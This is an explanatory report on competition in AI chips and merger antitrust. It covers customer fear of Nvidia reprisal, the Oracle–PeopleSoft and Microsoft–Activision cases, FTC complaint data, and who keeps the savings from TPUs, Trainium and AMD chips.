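### Fear of reprisal

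In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal quoted Jonathan Ross, then Groq's chief executive and now at Nvidia, as saying that many of the companies he met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard about it. Ross said they worried that Nvidia would deliver their chips late if they bought from someone else. Huang told investors the same month that Nvidia did its best to allocate chips fairly. Ross's account is secondhand evidence from a competitor who may have wanted to explain slow sales, and the customers were not named.

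No public evidence shows that Nvidia has delayed a delivery to punish a customer. Amazon and Google have designed competing chips for years and still buy many of Nvidia's, so if Nvidia does punish customers for using other chips, that hasn't deterred the largest ones. It may treat smaller customers differently, and a customer may not be able to tell whether a late delivery is due to a shortage or retaliation.

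Even a small risk of reprisal could keep a cloud company quiet about a merger. In the shortage example, a merger that raised the price of a chip by 6 would cost each cloud 90 across its 15 chips. An objection that raised the chance of a block by 10 percentage points would therefore be worth 9 to a cloud. If the vendor retaliated by giving five of that cloud's chips to a competitor, the cloud would lose 150, so a 6% chance of retaliation would cancel the benefit of objecting.

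Fear of mistreatment by Nvidia should matter most to neoclouds, which have no chips of their own. Google has the least to fear because it has its own chips, called TPUs. Microsoft falls in between, since it relies heavily on Nvidia but is too large a customer for Nvidia to mistreat without risk.

The Justice Department could test the fear that Nvidia retaliates with slower deliveries by comparing order and delivery dates before and after each customer bought from a competitor. It would have to allow for differences in the products ordered and in how soon each data center was ready. The department can compel Nvidia to hand over its order and delivery records, while a customer sees only its own deliveries.

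## Oracle–PeopleSoft and Microsoft–Activision: how much objections count

A cloud company that overcomes its fear of Nvidia and objects to a merger still has to persuade the antitrust agency, and perhaps a judge. In 2004 ten large customers testified in a US court against Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, but the government still lost its case to block the deal. Nvidia raised concerns about Microsoft's purchase of the games publisher Activision, then supported it after Microsoft offered Nvidia a contract.

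### Why ten customers failed to persuade a judge

In June 2003 Oracle made a hostile bid for PeopleSoft, a competing maker of software that large organizations use to manage their staff and accounts. The Justice Department sued, arguing that only Oracle, PeopleSoft and the German company SAP could serve the largest customers, so the merger would leave them with two sellers. The bid was worth $7.7 billion by the time of the trial, according to eWeek's *PeopleSoft Granted Hefty Discounts to Outsell Oracle*.

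The government's customer witnesses included DaimlerChrysler, Verizon and the state of North Dakota. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2004) stressed how consistently they said they would not switch to anyone but the three big sellers. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order Thereon* (2004), Judge Vaughn Walker didn't doubt their sincerity but found most of their testimony unhelpful.

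The legal question was what customers could do if the merged company raised its prices, but Walker thought the witnesses had mostly described what they preferred. Each said their company would have to accept a 10% increase, but none had worked out what it would cost to hire another firm to do the work or to adapt a different seller's program. Walker wrote that "unsubstantiated customer apprehensions do not substitute for hard evidence," and he counted the missing calculations against the government because buyers this experienced would normally make them before a large purchase.

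Oracle called fewer customers, but Walker found them more believable. They described things they had already done. The bank Fleet Boston had decided against a $12 million PeopleSoft upgrade and hired Fidelity to run its personnel systems instead. Emerson Electric had obtained a competitive price from Oracle in a negotiation where PeopleSoft was never a contender.

Walker may have been too hard on the government's witnesses. North Dakota's technology chief believed that competition between Oracle and PeopleSoft had cut each company's final bid by $6 million to $8 million. Walker also found that software fees were generally only 10% to 15% of the cost of installing and maintaining such a system. A 10% increase in the fees would raise the total cost by only 1% to 1.5%, and few customers would replace a system over that. The witnesses could have been right that they would pay the increase, even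 without a study to prove it.

The government also couldn't say clearly which customers counted as large and complex, and its own expert conceded that some such companies managed with other vendors' software, outside contractors or their old systems. The Justice Department didn't appeal, and Oracle completed the purchase in January 2005 for about $10.3 billion.

### What a cloud company could bring to court

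Chips are a much larger part of a cloud company's costs than software fees were for Oracle's customers. In the earlier two-cloud example, chips account for 30 of each unit's total cost of 40, so a 10% increase in the chip price raises the total by 7.5%. An increase that large gives a cloud company good reason to look for alternatives, and a judge would want proof that it had none.

Dated bids would be the most direct evidence. If Nvidia lowered its price a week after a cloud company showed it an offer from AMD, the emails between them would document the competition that the merger would end. One such episode might be a coincidence, so the cloud company should hand over its records for every large order. An economist could then compare the prices Nvidia charged when AMD bid with those it charged when AMD didn't.

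Evidence on switching costs would show how much protection the remaining alternatives give. In the earlier bargaining example, losing AMD's offer raised the chip price from 30 to 32 for a cloud provider with a good in-house chip and to 36 for one with a weaker chip. To support such numbers, a real company would need documents showing AMD's quoted price, the engineering budget for moving software off CUDA, and the full cost of the in-house chip.

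Tests that ran the same models on rival chips and recorded speed, power use and failures would help. Tests and plans from before the merger announcement would be more credible than later ones, because nobody could have designed them for the lawsuit. A customer's board paper proposing to move a fifth of next year's orders to AMD would show that AMD constrained Nvidia's prices, even if the customer had so far bought few AMD chips.

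These documents could also help Nvidia. In the two-cloud example, a 10% price increase raises the merged company's profit per chip from 22.5 to 25.5, so the increase becomes unprofitable once it loses about 12 of every 100 sales. If a cloud company's plans showed that it could move 15% of its orders to in-house chips, Nvidia could cite them as evidence that the increase wouldn't be profitable. The government could reply that a seller with such a high margin evidently doesn't lose many customers when it raises prices. Google would still be an awkward witness for the government, and Microsoft would be a better one because it has fewer chips of its own.

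Internal documents also reveal motives. IBM publicly opposed Oracle's bid, and a document shown at trial described a successful bid as bad for IBM because it could reduce revenue from IBM's alliance with PeopleSoft. Nvidia's lawyers would look for similar documents about Trainium or the TPU.

### What the FTC's records show about complaints

Few merger disputes reach a judge, so an objection's effect on the agency matters too. The Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) covers investigations from fiscal years 1996 to 2011 that reached a second request. Staff coded customers' reactions to 174 of these mergers, involving 236 markets. They counted a complaint as strong if customers credibly expressed concern that the merger would significantly harm competition, and they grouped weak complaints, silence and support for the deal together.

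In 111 of the 114 markets with strong complaints (97%), the FTC sought relief or the companies abandoned the deal after a full investigation. The same was true in 53 of the 122 markets without strong complaints (43%). But strong complaints mostly concerned mergers that would have left very few competitors, and the FTC tends to oppose those anyway.

| Significant competitors before and after the merger | FTC acted, with strong complaints | FTC acted, without strong complaints |
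|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 53 of 54 (98%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| 3 to 2 | 40 of 41 (98%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| 4 to 3 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 5 to 4 | no cases | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| 6 to 5 or more | 3 of 3 | 3 of 21 (14%) |

At the rates in the table, the FTC would have acted in about 74% of the markets without strong complaints, instead of 43%, if those markets had had the same mix of competitor numbers as the markets with strong complaints. The number of competitors therefore accounts for more than half of the 54-point gap and leaves about 23 points unexplained.

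The pattern is similar under another measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Where the merger would have produced a score between 5,000 and 7,000, the agency acted in 31 of 32 markets with strong complaints and in 11 of 22 without them.

The remaining gap doesn't prove that complaints cause enforcement. Customers complain about mergers that would hurt them, and the FTC can find evidence of the same harm in the companies' own documents. The coding adds to the problem because it comes from the memos in which staff advised the commissioners whether to act, and staff who had already found good evidence against a merger would be more inclined to call the complaints credible. An earlier FTC staff study by Coate and Ulrick, covering 1996 to 2003, found that verified complaints seemed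 to affect decisions even after accounting for market structure. But verifying a complaint usually means finding other evidence for it, so that study has the same problem. A better test would compare similar mergers where some customers stayed silent for an unrelated reason, such as fear of the buyer.

The data also stop at the agency's decision. If the FTC had handled the Oracle case, it would probably have been counted in the table as one where strong complaints succeeded.

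If Nvidia tried to buy AMD, how much complaints mattered would depend on which companies the FTC counted as competitors. If it counted only companies that sell GPUs on the open market, the deal would nearly leave a single seller, and the FTC nearly always acted in such cases, even without strong complaints. If it also counted Google and Amazon, the deal would reduce four competitors to three, and in past cases of that kind the FTC acted much more often when there were complaints. A cloud company's evidence on whether TPUs and Trainium can replace Nvidia's chips might therefore influence the outcome more than its opinion of the merger.

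### What share prices show about customers

Economists have also used share prices to look for harm from mergers, because share prices don't depend on what customers choose to tell officials. If investors expect a merger to raise prices, competitors' shares should rise when the companies announce it, and customers' shares should fall. Competitors' shares should then drop if an agency challenges the deal.

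Fee and Thomas (2004) tested this in *Sources of gains in horizontal mergers*, using American mergers from 1980 to 1997. Their sample contained 554 deals, according to Golubov's (2025) research survey, *Beyond the shareholders*. Rivals' shares rose when a merger was announced but didn't fall when an agency challenged it, and the average effect on customers was indistinguishable from zero. Fee and Thomas concluded that the mergers had mostly made companies more efficient and better able to bargain with suppliers.

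Shahrur (2005), in *Industry structure and horizontal takeovers*, similarly found that when a takeover raised the combined value of the merging companies, shares in their customers' industries also rose. When the combined value fell, customers' shares tended to fall too, which Shahrur attributed to bad news about the industry.

Both studies measured customers imperfectly. Fee and Thomas could identify only listed companies that bought at least a tenth of a seller's output, and Shahrur used whole industries instead of actual customers. Both relied on official industry codes to decide which companies competed. Gao, Peng and Strong point out in *Product similarity and the motives for related mergers* (2018) that such codes group companies by how they produce things. The American milk companies Suiza and Dean Foods, for example, had different codes, so a study using those codes would have missed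 their 2001 merger.

Gao and his coauthors instead compared companies' descriptions of their products. In 493 deals announced between 1998 and 2009, corporate customers that relied heavily on the merging companies' industry lost value at the announcement. The loss was larger where the buyer's products closely resembled its rivals', and selling prices in those cases rose more over the next three years. Fathollahi, Harford and Klasa likewise found in *Anticompetitive effects of horizontal acquisitions* (2022) that mergers in concentrated industries with similar products hurt dependent customers. An Nvidia purchase of AMD would have more in common with these deals than with the average merger.

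A cloud company's share price reflects its own profit, so even a perfect sample of these companies would provide little evidence of how a merger affects their users. In the two-cloud example, the share price of a cloud that makes half its chips should not change, although users lose 115.5 in consumer surplus, and the share price of a cloud that makes all its chips should rise. Investors may also expect the authorities to block the worst mergers, in which case share prices would hardly react to them.

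### Lobbying and political influence

Most research on merger lobbying is about the companies that want to merge. Testoni, Zhang and Shi (2024) note in *Acquisitions’ Competitive Threat and Antitrust Lobbying by Targets’ Rivals* that earlier work on rivals studied how they adapt after a deal and overlooked that they might try to sabotage it beforehand.

Buyers have reason to lobby. Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang (2018), in *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying*, found that an unfavorable review reduced the buyer's value by 2.8%. Buyers that had lobbied more before announcing a deal tended to get better results. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, the sample was 370 American deals from 2008 to 2014, each worth over $100 million. The lobbying may not have caused the better results, since companies that lobby heavily may also hire better lawyers or choose safer deals.

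Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, offer stronger evidence of cause and effect. They found that merging companies got more favorable reviews if they were based in the districts of powerful members of the congressional committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. To rule out other explanations, they studied changes in these links that the companies probably did not cause. They concluded that politics makes it harder for the agencies to judge mergers independently.

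Neither study measures what an opponent's lobbying achieves. If political connections help a buyer, they might also help a large customer that wants to block the deal. Amazon spent more than three times as much on lobbying as Nvidia in 2025. Users of cloud services have no comparable influence.

### How Microsoft won Nvidia's support

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* games, for $68.7 billion. Nvidia runs GeForce Now, which streams games people own from its data centers. Microsoft has a competing service, and Activision had withdrawn its games from GeForce Now in 2020. The purchase would let Microsoft decide whether they returned, so this time Nvidia was the company at risk of foreclosure.

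The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2022. The next month Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Nvidia and Google had raised concerns with the agency. According to one of those people, Nvidia had stressed the need for equal access to games but had not directly opposed the purchase.

On February 21, 2023, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a ten-year agreement to license Microsoft's PC games to Nvidia's GeForce Now, with Activision's to be added if Microsoft's acquisition of the company went through. Nvidia said the agreement resolved its concerns and that it now fully supported the acquisition. It had a reason to want the authorities' approval, because without it Nvidia would not get Activision's games under the agreement.

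The two-cloud example shows why such settlements are attractive. When both clouds buy all their chips, the merger costs cloud A 76 and users 152, and raises the merged chip company's gross profit by 126. If A's objection would raise the chance of a block by 10 percentage points, the objection is worth 7.6 to A and costs the chip company 12.6. Both would be better off if the chip company paid A 10 to drop it. Users, who have no say in the settlement, would lose the 15.2 that the objection was worth to them.

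The chip company could also promise to keep its chips at the old price for A alone. The clouds and users would then do as well as they did when A made all its own chips, so A would gain 84 from the merger, while B and the users would lose. The chip company's gross profit would still rise from 900 to 951. Users would keep the old price only if B got the same promise.

Nvidia's customers did better than the users in this example, because GeForce Now subscribers gained access to games they could not stream before. But the published terms did not limit what Nvidia could charge for the service or what Microsoft could charge for games. In October 2025, Microsoft raised the US price of its most complete game subscription from $19.99 to $29.99 a month. An agreement about access to games could not have prevented that increase, whether or not the merger caused it.

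The authorities disagreed about how much such agreements were worth. Britain's CMA blocked the purchase in April 2023, two months after Nvidia endorsed it. It estimated that Microsoft had 60% to 70% of cloud gaming, and it doubted that the licenses Microsoft offered would suit services with other business models, such as multigame subscriptions. The European Commission approved the deal in May on condition that, for ten years, European players could use any streaming service to play Activision games they had bought, even one that had not negotiated its own agreement with Microsoft.

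In July 2023 a US judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to halt the purchase, partly because Microsoft's agreements would bring Activision's games to more streaming services. Sony, which makes the PlayStation and had opposed the deal throughout, signed a ten-year agreement for *Call of Duty* a few days later. Microsoft then met the CMA's objection by selling Ubisoft, another publisher, the streaming rights to Activision's games outside Europe. It completed the purchase in October.

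A similar settlement over AMD would be harder to write. *Call of Duty* will still be recognizable in ten years, but a guaranteed price for today's chip is worth little once a better one is on sale. Nvidia would probably have to promise a large cloud company a discount on each new generation or a place near the front of the line for deliveries. Either promise could help that company at the expense of its competitors. If a cloud company suddenly dropped its objection, the agency could demand any contract the company had signed with Nvidia since the deal was announced and ask whether smaller cloud companies could buy on the same terms.

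## Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips: who keeps the savings from competition

A cloud company or AI developer that saves money by using a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips can keep the saving or pass some of it on to customers. In 2025 and 2026 a few large AI developers seem to have gained a lot from such alternatives, while Nvidia's margin hardly changed. It is hard to tell how much ordinary users gained, because AI also became cheaper for other reasons.

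### How much of a saving can reach users

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60% of its total cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If competition cut the price of servers by 20%, the total cost would fall by 12%. An AI developer that spends 60% of its budget on computing would save about 7% if its cloud company passed on the whole 12%. Users would save at most 7%. If the cloud company and the developer each passed on two-thirds of what they saved, users would save about 3%.

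The saving would also come gradually, because it applies only to new servers and cloud companies use servers for years. Still, even a small percentage saving is a lot of money for a large developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a 12% saving would be worth about $1.2 billion a quarter.

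### Nvidia's margin and the price of its servers

Nvidia has not published an average selling price for its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Its gross margin is therefore the best public sign of whether competition is hurting it. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 25, 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. During that year, Google was selling TPUs to outside customers and AMD's data center revenue was growing by more than 100%. Competition didn't reduce Nvidia's margin, though it may have kept the margin from rising further.

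Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer, and 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year. fnnews (2026) links the decline to soaring memory prices. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, cite unnamed sources who say the companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle have told those customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases on systems shipped from early 2027.

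A lower percentage margin doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia is absorbing part of the cost. Suppose a system sells for 100 and costs 25 to produce. If the cost rises by 4 and Nvidia raises the price by 4, it still earns 75 per system, but its margin falls from 75% to 72%. If it instead raised the price by 15 and its margin fell to 72%, it would earn about 83 per system. The reported 15% isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's margin because it applies to complete servers, whose builders may buy some of the memory themselves. Still, the forecast isn't evidence that Nvidia is giving up profit to its customers.

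### Why cloud rental prices rose again

In June 2025 Amazon cut rental prices for some Nvidia chips by up to 45%. In January 2026 it raised prices by about 15% for capacity that customers reserve in advance. A server with eight H200 chips went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. The price of one-year contracts for the older H100 rose from about $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026, according to an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

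The rental price of the H100, a chip released in 2022, rose because demand grew faster than supply. It rose even though newer chips normally make older ones cheaper to rent and customers had more kinds of AI chip to choose from than before. Cloud providers had bought many H100s years earlier, so most of the increase probably went to them rather than to Nvidia. Large customers negotiate their own rates, so published prices are only a rough guide to what a company like Anthropic pays.

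### AI prices fell much faster than chip prices could

Prices for using AI models, by contrast, have fallen. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that is much faster than the average. Estimates depend heavily on the test, and earlier ones cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

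Smaller chip margins could explain very little of this. If Nvidia gave up its entire 75% margin, its chips would sell for a quarter of their current price. Servers make up 60% of a data center's cost, so the total would fall by at most 45%, which is less than a twofold reduction. This could happen only once.

Most of the decline must therefore come from other sources. Developers have trained smaller models to do the work of larger ones, and better software gets more answers out of the same chip. *The Price of Progress* puts the overall fall in prices at about 5- to 10-fold a year and estimates that better algorithms account for about threefold. The second estimate uses only open models, which many companies compete to offer, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of roughly two or three includes faster chips, better manufacturing and smaller profits for AI developers. Competition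 between chip designers probably contributes by improving each generation of chips, but these price estimates can't show how much.

One price cut shows how hard it is to tell whether cheaper chips lead to lower prices for AI customers. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $25 per million tokens of output, a third of what it had charged for the previous version. That month, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that most of the computing behind the new model ran on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Cheaper chips may have made the cut possible. But the model was new, and Google and OpenAI had released strong competitors within the previous two weeks, so Anthropic might have cut its price even if the model had run on Nvidia's chips.

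### Google's TPUs: buyers seem to keep most of the saving

The most detailed cost comparison is for Google's TPU. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran the same open model on Google's TPUv7 and two Nvidia chips. At 100 tokens per second per user, the costs were as follows.

| Chip | Cost per million tokens | Saving with the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | $0.181 | – |
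| Nvidia B200 | $0.222 | 19% |
| Nvidia B300 | $0.276 | 34% |

No one is known to have paid these prices. Ibarra and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, measured the chips' speed but estimated what each chip costs to own and run. They tested one model, and the TPU didn't win every comparison. Nvidia's larger GB300 system had an advantage of about 30% at middling response times when it used separate chips to read prompts and write answers. Google's software for outside customers did not yet fully support that method. Nvidia's chips also kept their lead when they ran the model with less precise arithmetic, which is faster but somewhat lowers the quality of the answers.

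The estimates also indicate how Google and its customers divide the saving. In the test with the highest output, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 for an outside buyer, and 77% more for Google itself. Work that costs $100 on B200s would cost the outside buyer about $66 and Google about $57. The buyer keeps about $34 of the $43 difference, or roughly three-quarters. At the speed in the table, the buyer's share would be about 60%. The other $9 isn't necessarily all profit for Google, because some of it may reflect higher costs for outside buyers.

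The largest outside buyer of Google's TPUs is Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is buying 400,000 for about $10 billion, in racks that Broadcom sells to it directly, and renting the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion. They estimate that a rented TPU costs up to 30% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, and that Google's own cost is about 44% less. Google and Anthropic have confirmed the overall agreement, but the prices are SemiAnalysis's estimates. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it recovers some of any discount it gives.

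Smaller customers have had more trouble getting TPUs outside Google's cloud. Neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested have a strong incentive to avoid TPUs and AMD's chips, according to Patel and colleagues. Google has instead worked with Fluidstack, a neocloud that rents buildings from former bitcoin miners. Google has promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack can't, which is a cost of competing with Nvidia that isn't included in the price of a chip.

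### Amazon's Trainium: a seller that is also a shareholder

In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centers for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. It expected Anthropic to use more than a million by the end of that year. Amazon advertises that its Trainium2 servers give 30% to 40% better performance for the price than its servers with Nvidia chips, which would make the same work 23% to 29% cheaper. This is Amazon's own claim, and the price Anthropic pays isn't public.

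Amazon expects to keep part of the saving from its Trainium chips rather than pass it all on to customers. Its chief executive told shareholders in April 2026 that Trainium would eventually save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending, and that it would raise Amazon's operating margin by several percentage points compared with using other companies' chips for inference.

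The price Anthropic pays for Amazon's chips would be hard to interpret even if it were public, because Amazon is also a shareholder in Anthropic. A startup that Amazon hasn't invested in might pay more for the same chips.

### AMD pays its largest customers in shares

AMD has disclosed an unusually generous discount. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys more chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600. In February 2026 AMD made a similar six-gigawatt agreement with Meta.

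If OpenAI earned half of its AMD shares and sold them at $300 each, it would receive $24 billion. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each of their shares would be a smaller part of the company. This is the best-documented gain in these episodes, since AMD had to describe the terms to its investors, but its final size depends on future orders and share prices.

OpenAI's users may gain little from the shares. A lower price per chip would reduce the cost of every answer OpenAI sells, but OpenAI can't easily set prices based on shares that may be worth a lot or nothing. Other AMD customers don't get the shares, but they could gain later if the two agreements make AMD large enough to push down chip prices for everyone.

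### Did OpenAI save 30% by threatening to leave Nvidia?

Patel and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia systems before installing any TPUs, because of the threat Google's chips posed to Nvidia. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described this as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated, but the original article bases the figure on SemiAnalysis's cost model and doesn't report a lower price. It argues that Nvidia prefers to invest in its customers rather than cut prices, because cuts would lower its margin and alarm its shareholders.

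An investment from a supplier is worth less to a customer than a discount of the same size. Suppose OpenAI buys systems from Nvidia for $100, and Nvidia gives it $30 in exchange for new OpenAI shares. OpenAI needs only $70 from elsewhere, but if the shares are worth $30, the systems still cost it $100. It saves money only if Nvidia pays more for the shares than other investors would.

The form of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI also affects whether users benefit. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Money tied to each new batch of chips works somewhat like a discount on that batch. But in February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a larger funding round. A single investment doesn't make the next chip cheaper, so it gives OpenAI little reason to charge its users less.

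OpenAI very likely got better terms because it had alternatives, as bargaining theory predicts. But the 30% figure is one research firm's estimate of what those terms were worth, and no published contract or invoice supports it.

### Several chip sellers, but the same factories and memory

Competition lowers prices mainly when a seller who charges less can supply more. AI chip designers often can't increase supply, because nearly all of them depend on TSMC to make their chips. They also buy memory from the same three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The chips that cloud companies design need this memory too, so Ford and King expect cloud companies' independence from Nvidia to depend partly on how much of it they can get.

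In the earlier shortage example, there were enough chips for 30 units of computing, and users paid 70 for each. If a new chip designer got half of the manufacturing capacity and made equally good chips, there would still be only 30 units, so users would still pay 70. Neither designer would have to lower its price, because both could sell everything they made. But each would be willing to pay TSMC or a memory company more for an extra batch, so competition between them would mostly benefit their suppliers.

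Users gain if the new designer gets more computing out of the same materials. If its chips did 20% more work, total supply would rise to 33 units, the price would fall to 67, and consumer surplus would rise from 450 to 544.5. Competition can therefore still help users during a shortage, but through better chips rather than sellers undercutting each other.

A shortage of electricity can have the same effect as a shortage of chips. Patel and colleagues considered power Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, partly because Google could take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data center company. Cheaper chips wouldn't have solved that problem, though chips that did more work per watt would have helped.

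### What a monopoly over AI could do to a whole country

High AI prices can also affect people who never use AI. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025), Athey and Scott Morton model a small country that imports AI from a single foreign company. One part of the economy employs skilled and unskilled workers and doesn't use AI. In the other part, many firms sell slightly different products, and new firms enter until entering brings no extra profit. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers, who move to the part without AI and push down wages there.

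The AI company can charge these firms a usage fee or an access fee. A usage fee, which firms pay for every unit they produce, raises their costs and their prices. An access fee, a fixed amount for each firm, reduces the number of firms the market can support, so buyers have fewer products to choose from. Both fees also take money out of the country.

The model combines these effects in one formula:

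W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

W is welfare, measured as real income, m is the cost of producing one unit, and Y is national income. The subscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. α is the share of spending that goes to the part of the economy that can use AI, F is a fixed fee that each firm pays at home, and φ is the AI company's access fee. σ measures how readily buyers switch between products.

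If α is one-half and σ is 3, cheap AI that halves production costs and has no access fee raises welfare by about 41% before any change in national income. If the AI company instead charges so much for usage that production costs fall by only 20%, and adds an access fee a quarter as large as F, the number of firms falls by a fifth at the same national income and welfare rises by only about 6%. A 6% fall in national income would cancel that gain.

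Firms can always go back to hiring workers, which limits what the AI company can charge. Athey and Scott Morton show that the company typically uses both fees and raises them until firms only just prefer AI to workers. If a government caps one fee, the company may therefore raise the other.

Displaced workers can lose twice, which the paper calls "double harm". Their wages fall when AI arrives, even if it is cheap. If the AI company later raises its price, the products these workers buy become more expensive, but firms don't rehire them as long as AI remains even slightly cheaper than workers. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that a high price can sometimes protect workers. In their model, an AI company that cares most about a stable labor market should temporarily charge more than the price that maximizes its profit, especially if its AI could displace people on low incomes. A company that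 values overall welfare as well as profit should charge closer to cost. Restrepo is a member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI. The two papers are compatible if price increases large enough to stop firms from adopting AI protect jobs, while smaller ones only make products more expensive.

Athey and Scott Morton model AI services, not chips. A higher chip price would act like the usage fee in their model if clouds and AI developers passed it on. A lump sum for early access to new chips, like the one in the earlier two-cloud example, would act like the model's access fee.

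The loss of national income matters less in the United States, where Nvidia's employees, many of its shareholders and the government receive much of the money it earns. It matters more in a country that buys its AI from abroad. The model leaves out both the chain of chip makers and cloud companies and the research that could improve AI. It shows how a monopoly could cause these harms but doesn't estimate how large they are in practice.

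### Do high margins pay for better chips?

Nvidia's supporters can argue that its profits pay for research and encourage others to compete. Athey and Scott Morton accept that limiting profits too much could weaken the incentive to invest in AI.

Nvidia does spend more as it earns more. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% from a year earlier to $9.2 billion, but its revenue rose 103%. The expenses were less than 8% of revenue, and Nvidia returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders. In fiscal 2026, which ended in January, it had operating expenses of $16.7 billion and operating income of $137.3 billion, both excluding employees' pay in shares, according to its annual results.

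If Nvidia had charged 20% less in the October quarter and sold the same amount, it would still have had about $54 billion left after operating expenses, so it doesn't need a 75% margin to pay for its current research.

The stronger argument is that companies invest in research because of the profits they expect. Nvidia worked on AI chips for years before they became so profitable, and a company that expected the government to take away its profits after a success would take fewer risks. But Nvidia also has to expect to lose customers if its next chip is disappointing. Buying AMD would increase Nvidia's profits and make it less likely to lose those customers, so it could well reduce Nvidia's incentive to improve.

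There is better evidence that high margins attract competitors. Nvidia's prices are so far above its production costs that Google can charge less, pay Broadcom a generous margin and still make money. Nvidia's deal with Groq, at more than twice the startup's last valuation, will probably encourage others to design AI chips too.

High margins aren't the only reason companies develop competing chips. Google began work on the TPU after realizing in 2013 that it would have to double its number of data centers to use AI on a large scale, according to Patel and colleagues. It built the chips for its own needs and started selling them to outsiders only about a decade later. Few startups could wait that long. And if Nvidia uses its profits to absorb the competitors they attract, as it did with much of Groq, its customers never get the lower prices that would justify the high ones. The argument that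 margins attract competitors therefore supports both tolerating Nvidia's prices and stopping it from buying AMD.

### Who has gained so far

Among the cloud companies, Google and Amazon have gained most, because they pay less for their own chips than for Nvidia's and don't have to pass on the whole difference. Microsoft has gained less from its own chips and is more exposed to the price increases planned for 2027. All three have probably benefited from higher rents on older Nvidia chips. No cloud company publishes its profit on each type of chip, so these conclusions rest on SemiAnalysis's estimates and the companies' statements to shareholders.

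Anthropic and OpenAI are among the AI developers that have benefited from chip competition. Anthropic has two alternatives to Nvidia that appear to cost much less, and OpenAI has a claim on AMD's shares. A small developer that rents Nvidia chips at published prices may have paid more in early 2026 than a few months earlier.

Consumers get far more from AI for their money than they did in 2025, but chip competition probably accounts for only a small part of that. The gain often comes as better service rather than a lower price. OpenAI's standard subscription, for example, has cost $20 a month in the United States since 2023. People who use free services would notice more expensive chips mainly through tighter limits, slower answers or more advertising.

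Nvidia has lost some orders to its competitors but has kept its margin and doubled its revenue. AMD has won very large customers by giving away part of its own value. Memory companies have gained from every chip designer's growth, and their price increases will offset some of what cloud companies save by switching chips.

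## Should antitrust law protect competitors or prices?

If Nvidia bought AMD, it might never be possible to show that an AI subscription cost more as a result, because many other things affect its price. American merger law doesn't require such proof. The Clayton Act forbids purchases whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", but it doesn't define competition. Judges and economists have long disagreed about whether the law should aim for low prices, many independent companies, or something in between. The answer affects how much a cloud company's complaint about a chip merger should count.

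### Brown Shoe and the value of small companies

In 1956 Brown, the third-largest seller of shoes in the United States, merged with Kinney, another large shoe company. Brown owned or controlled more than 1,230 shops and Kinney more than 350. In *Brown Shoe Co., Inc. v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to undo the merger. Neither company was dominant. Brown made about 4% of the country's shoes and Kinney about 0.5%. In some cities they together sold more than 20% of women's shoes, but the Court also worried about cities where their combined share was only a little over 5%.

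In an opinion that lawyers on both sides of the dispute still quote, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the law protects "competition, not competitors", and that a chain may grow even if independent shops suffer. But he also wrote that Congress wanted to promote competition by protecting small, locally owned businesses, and had accepted that prices would sometimes be higher as a result. The two statements are compatible if the law favors having many shops, even when buyers pay somewhat more, but doesn't shield any particular shop from a better competitor.

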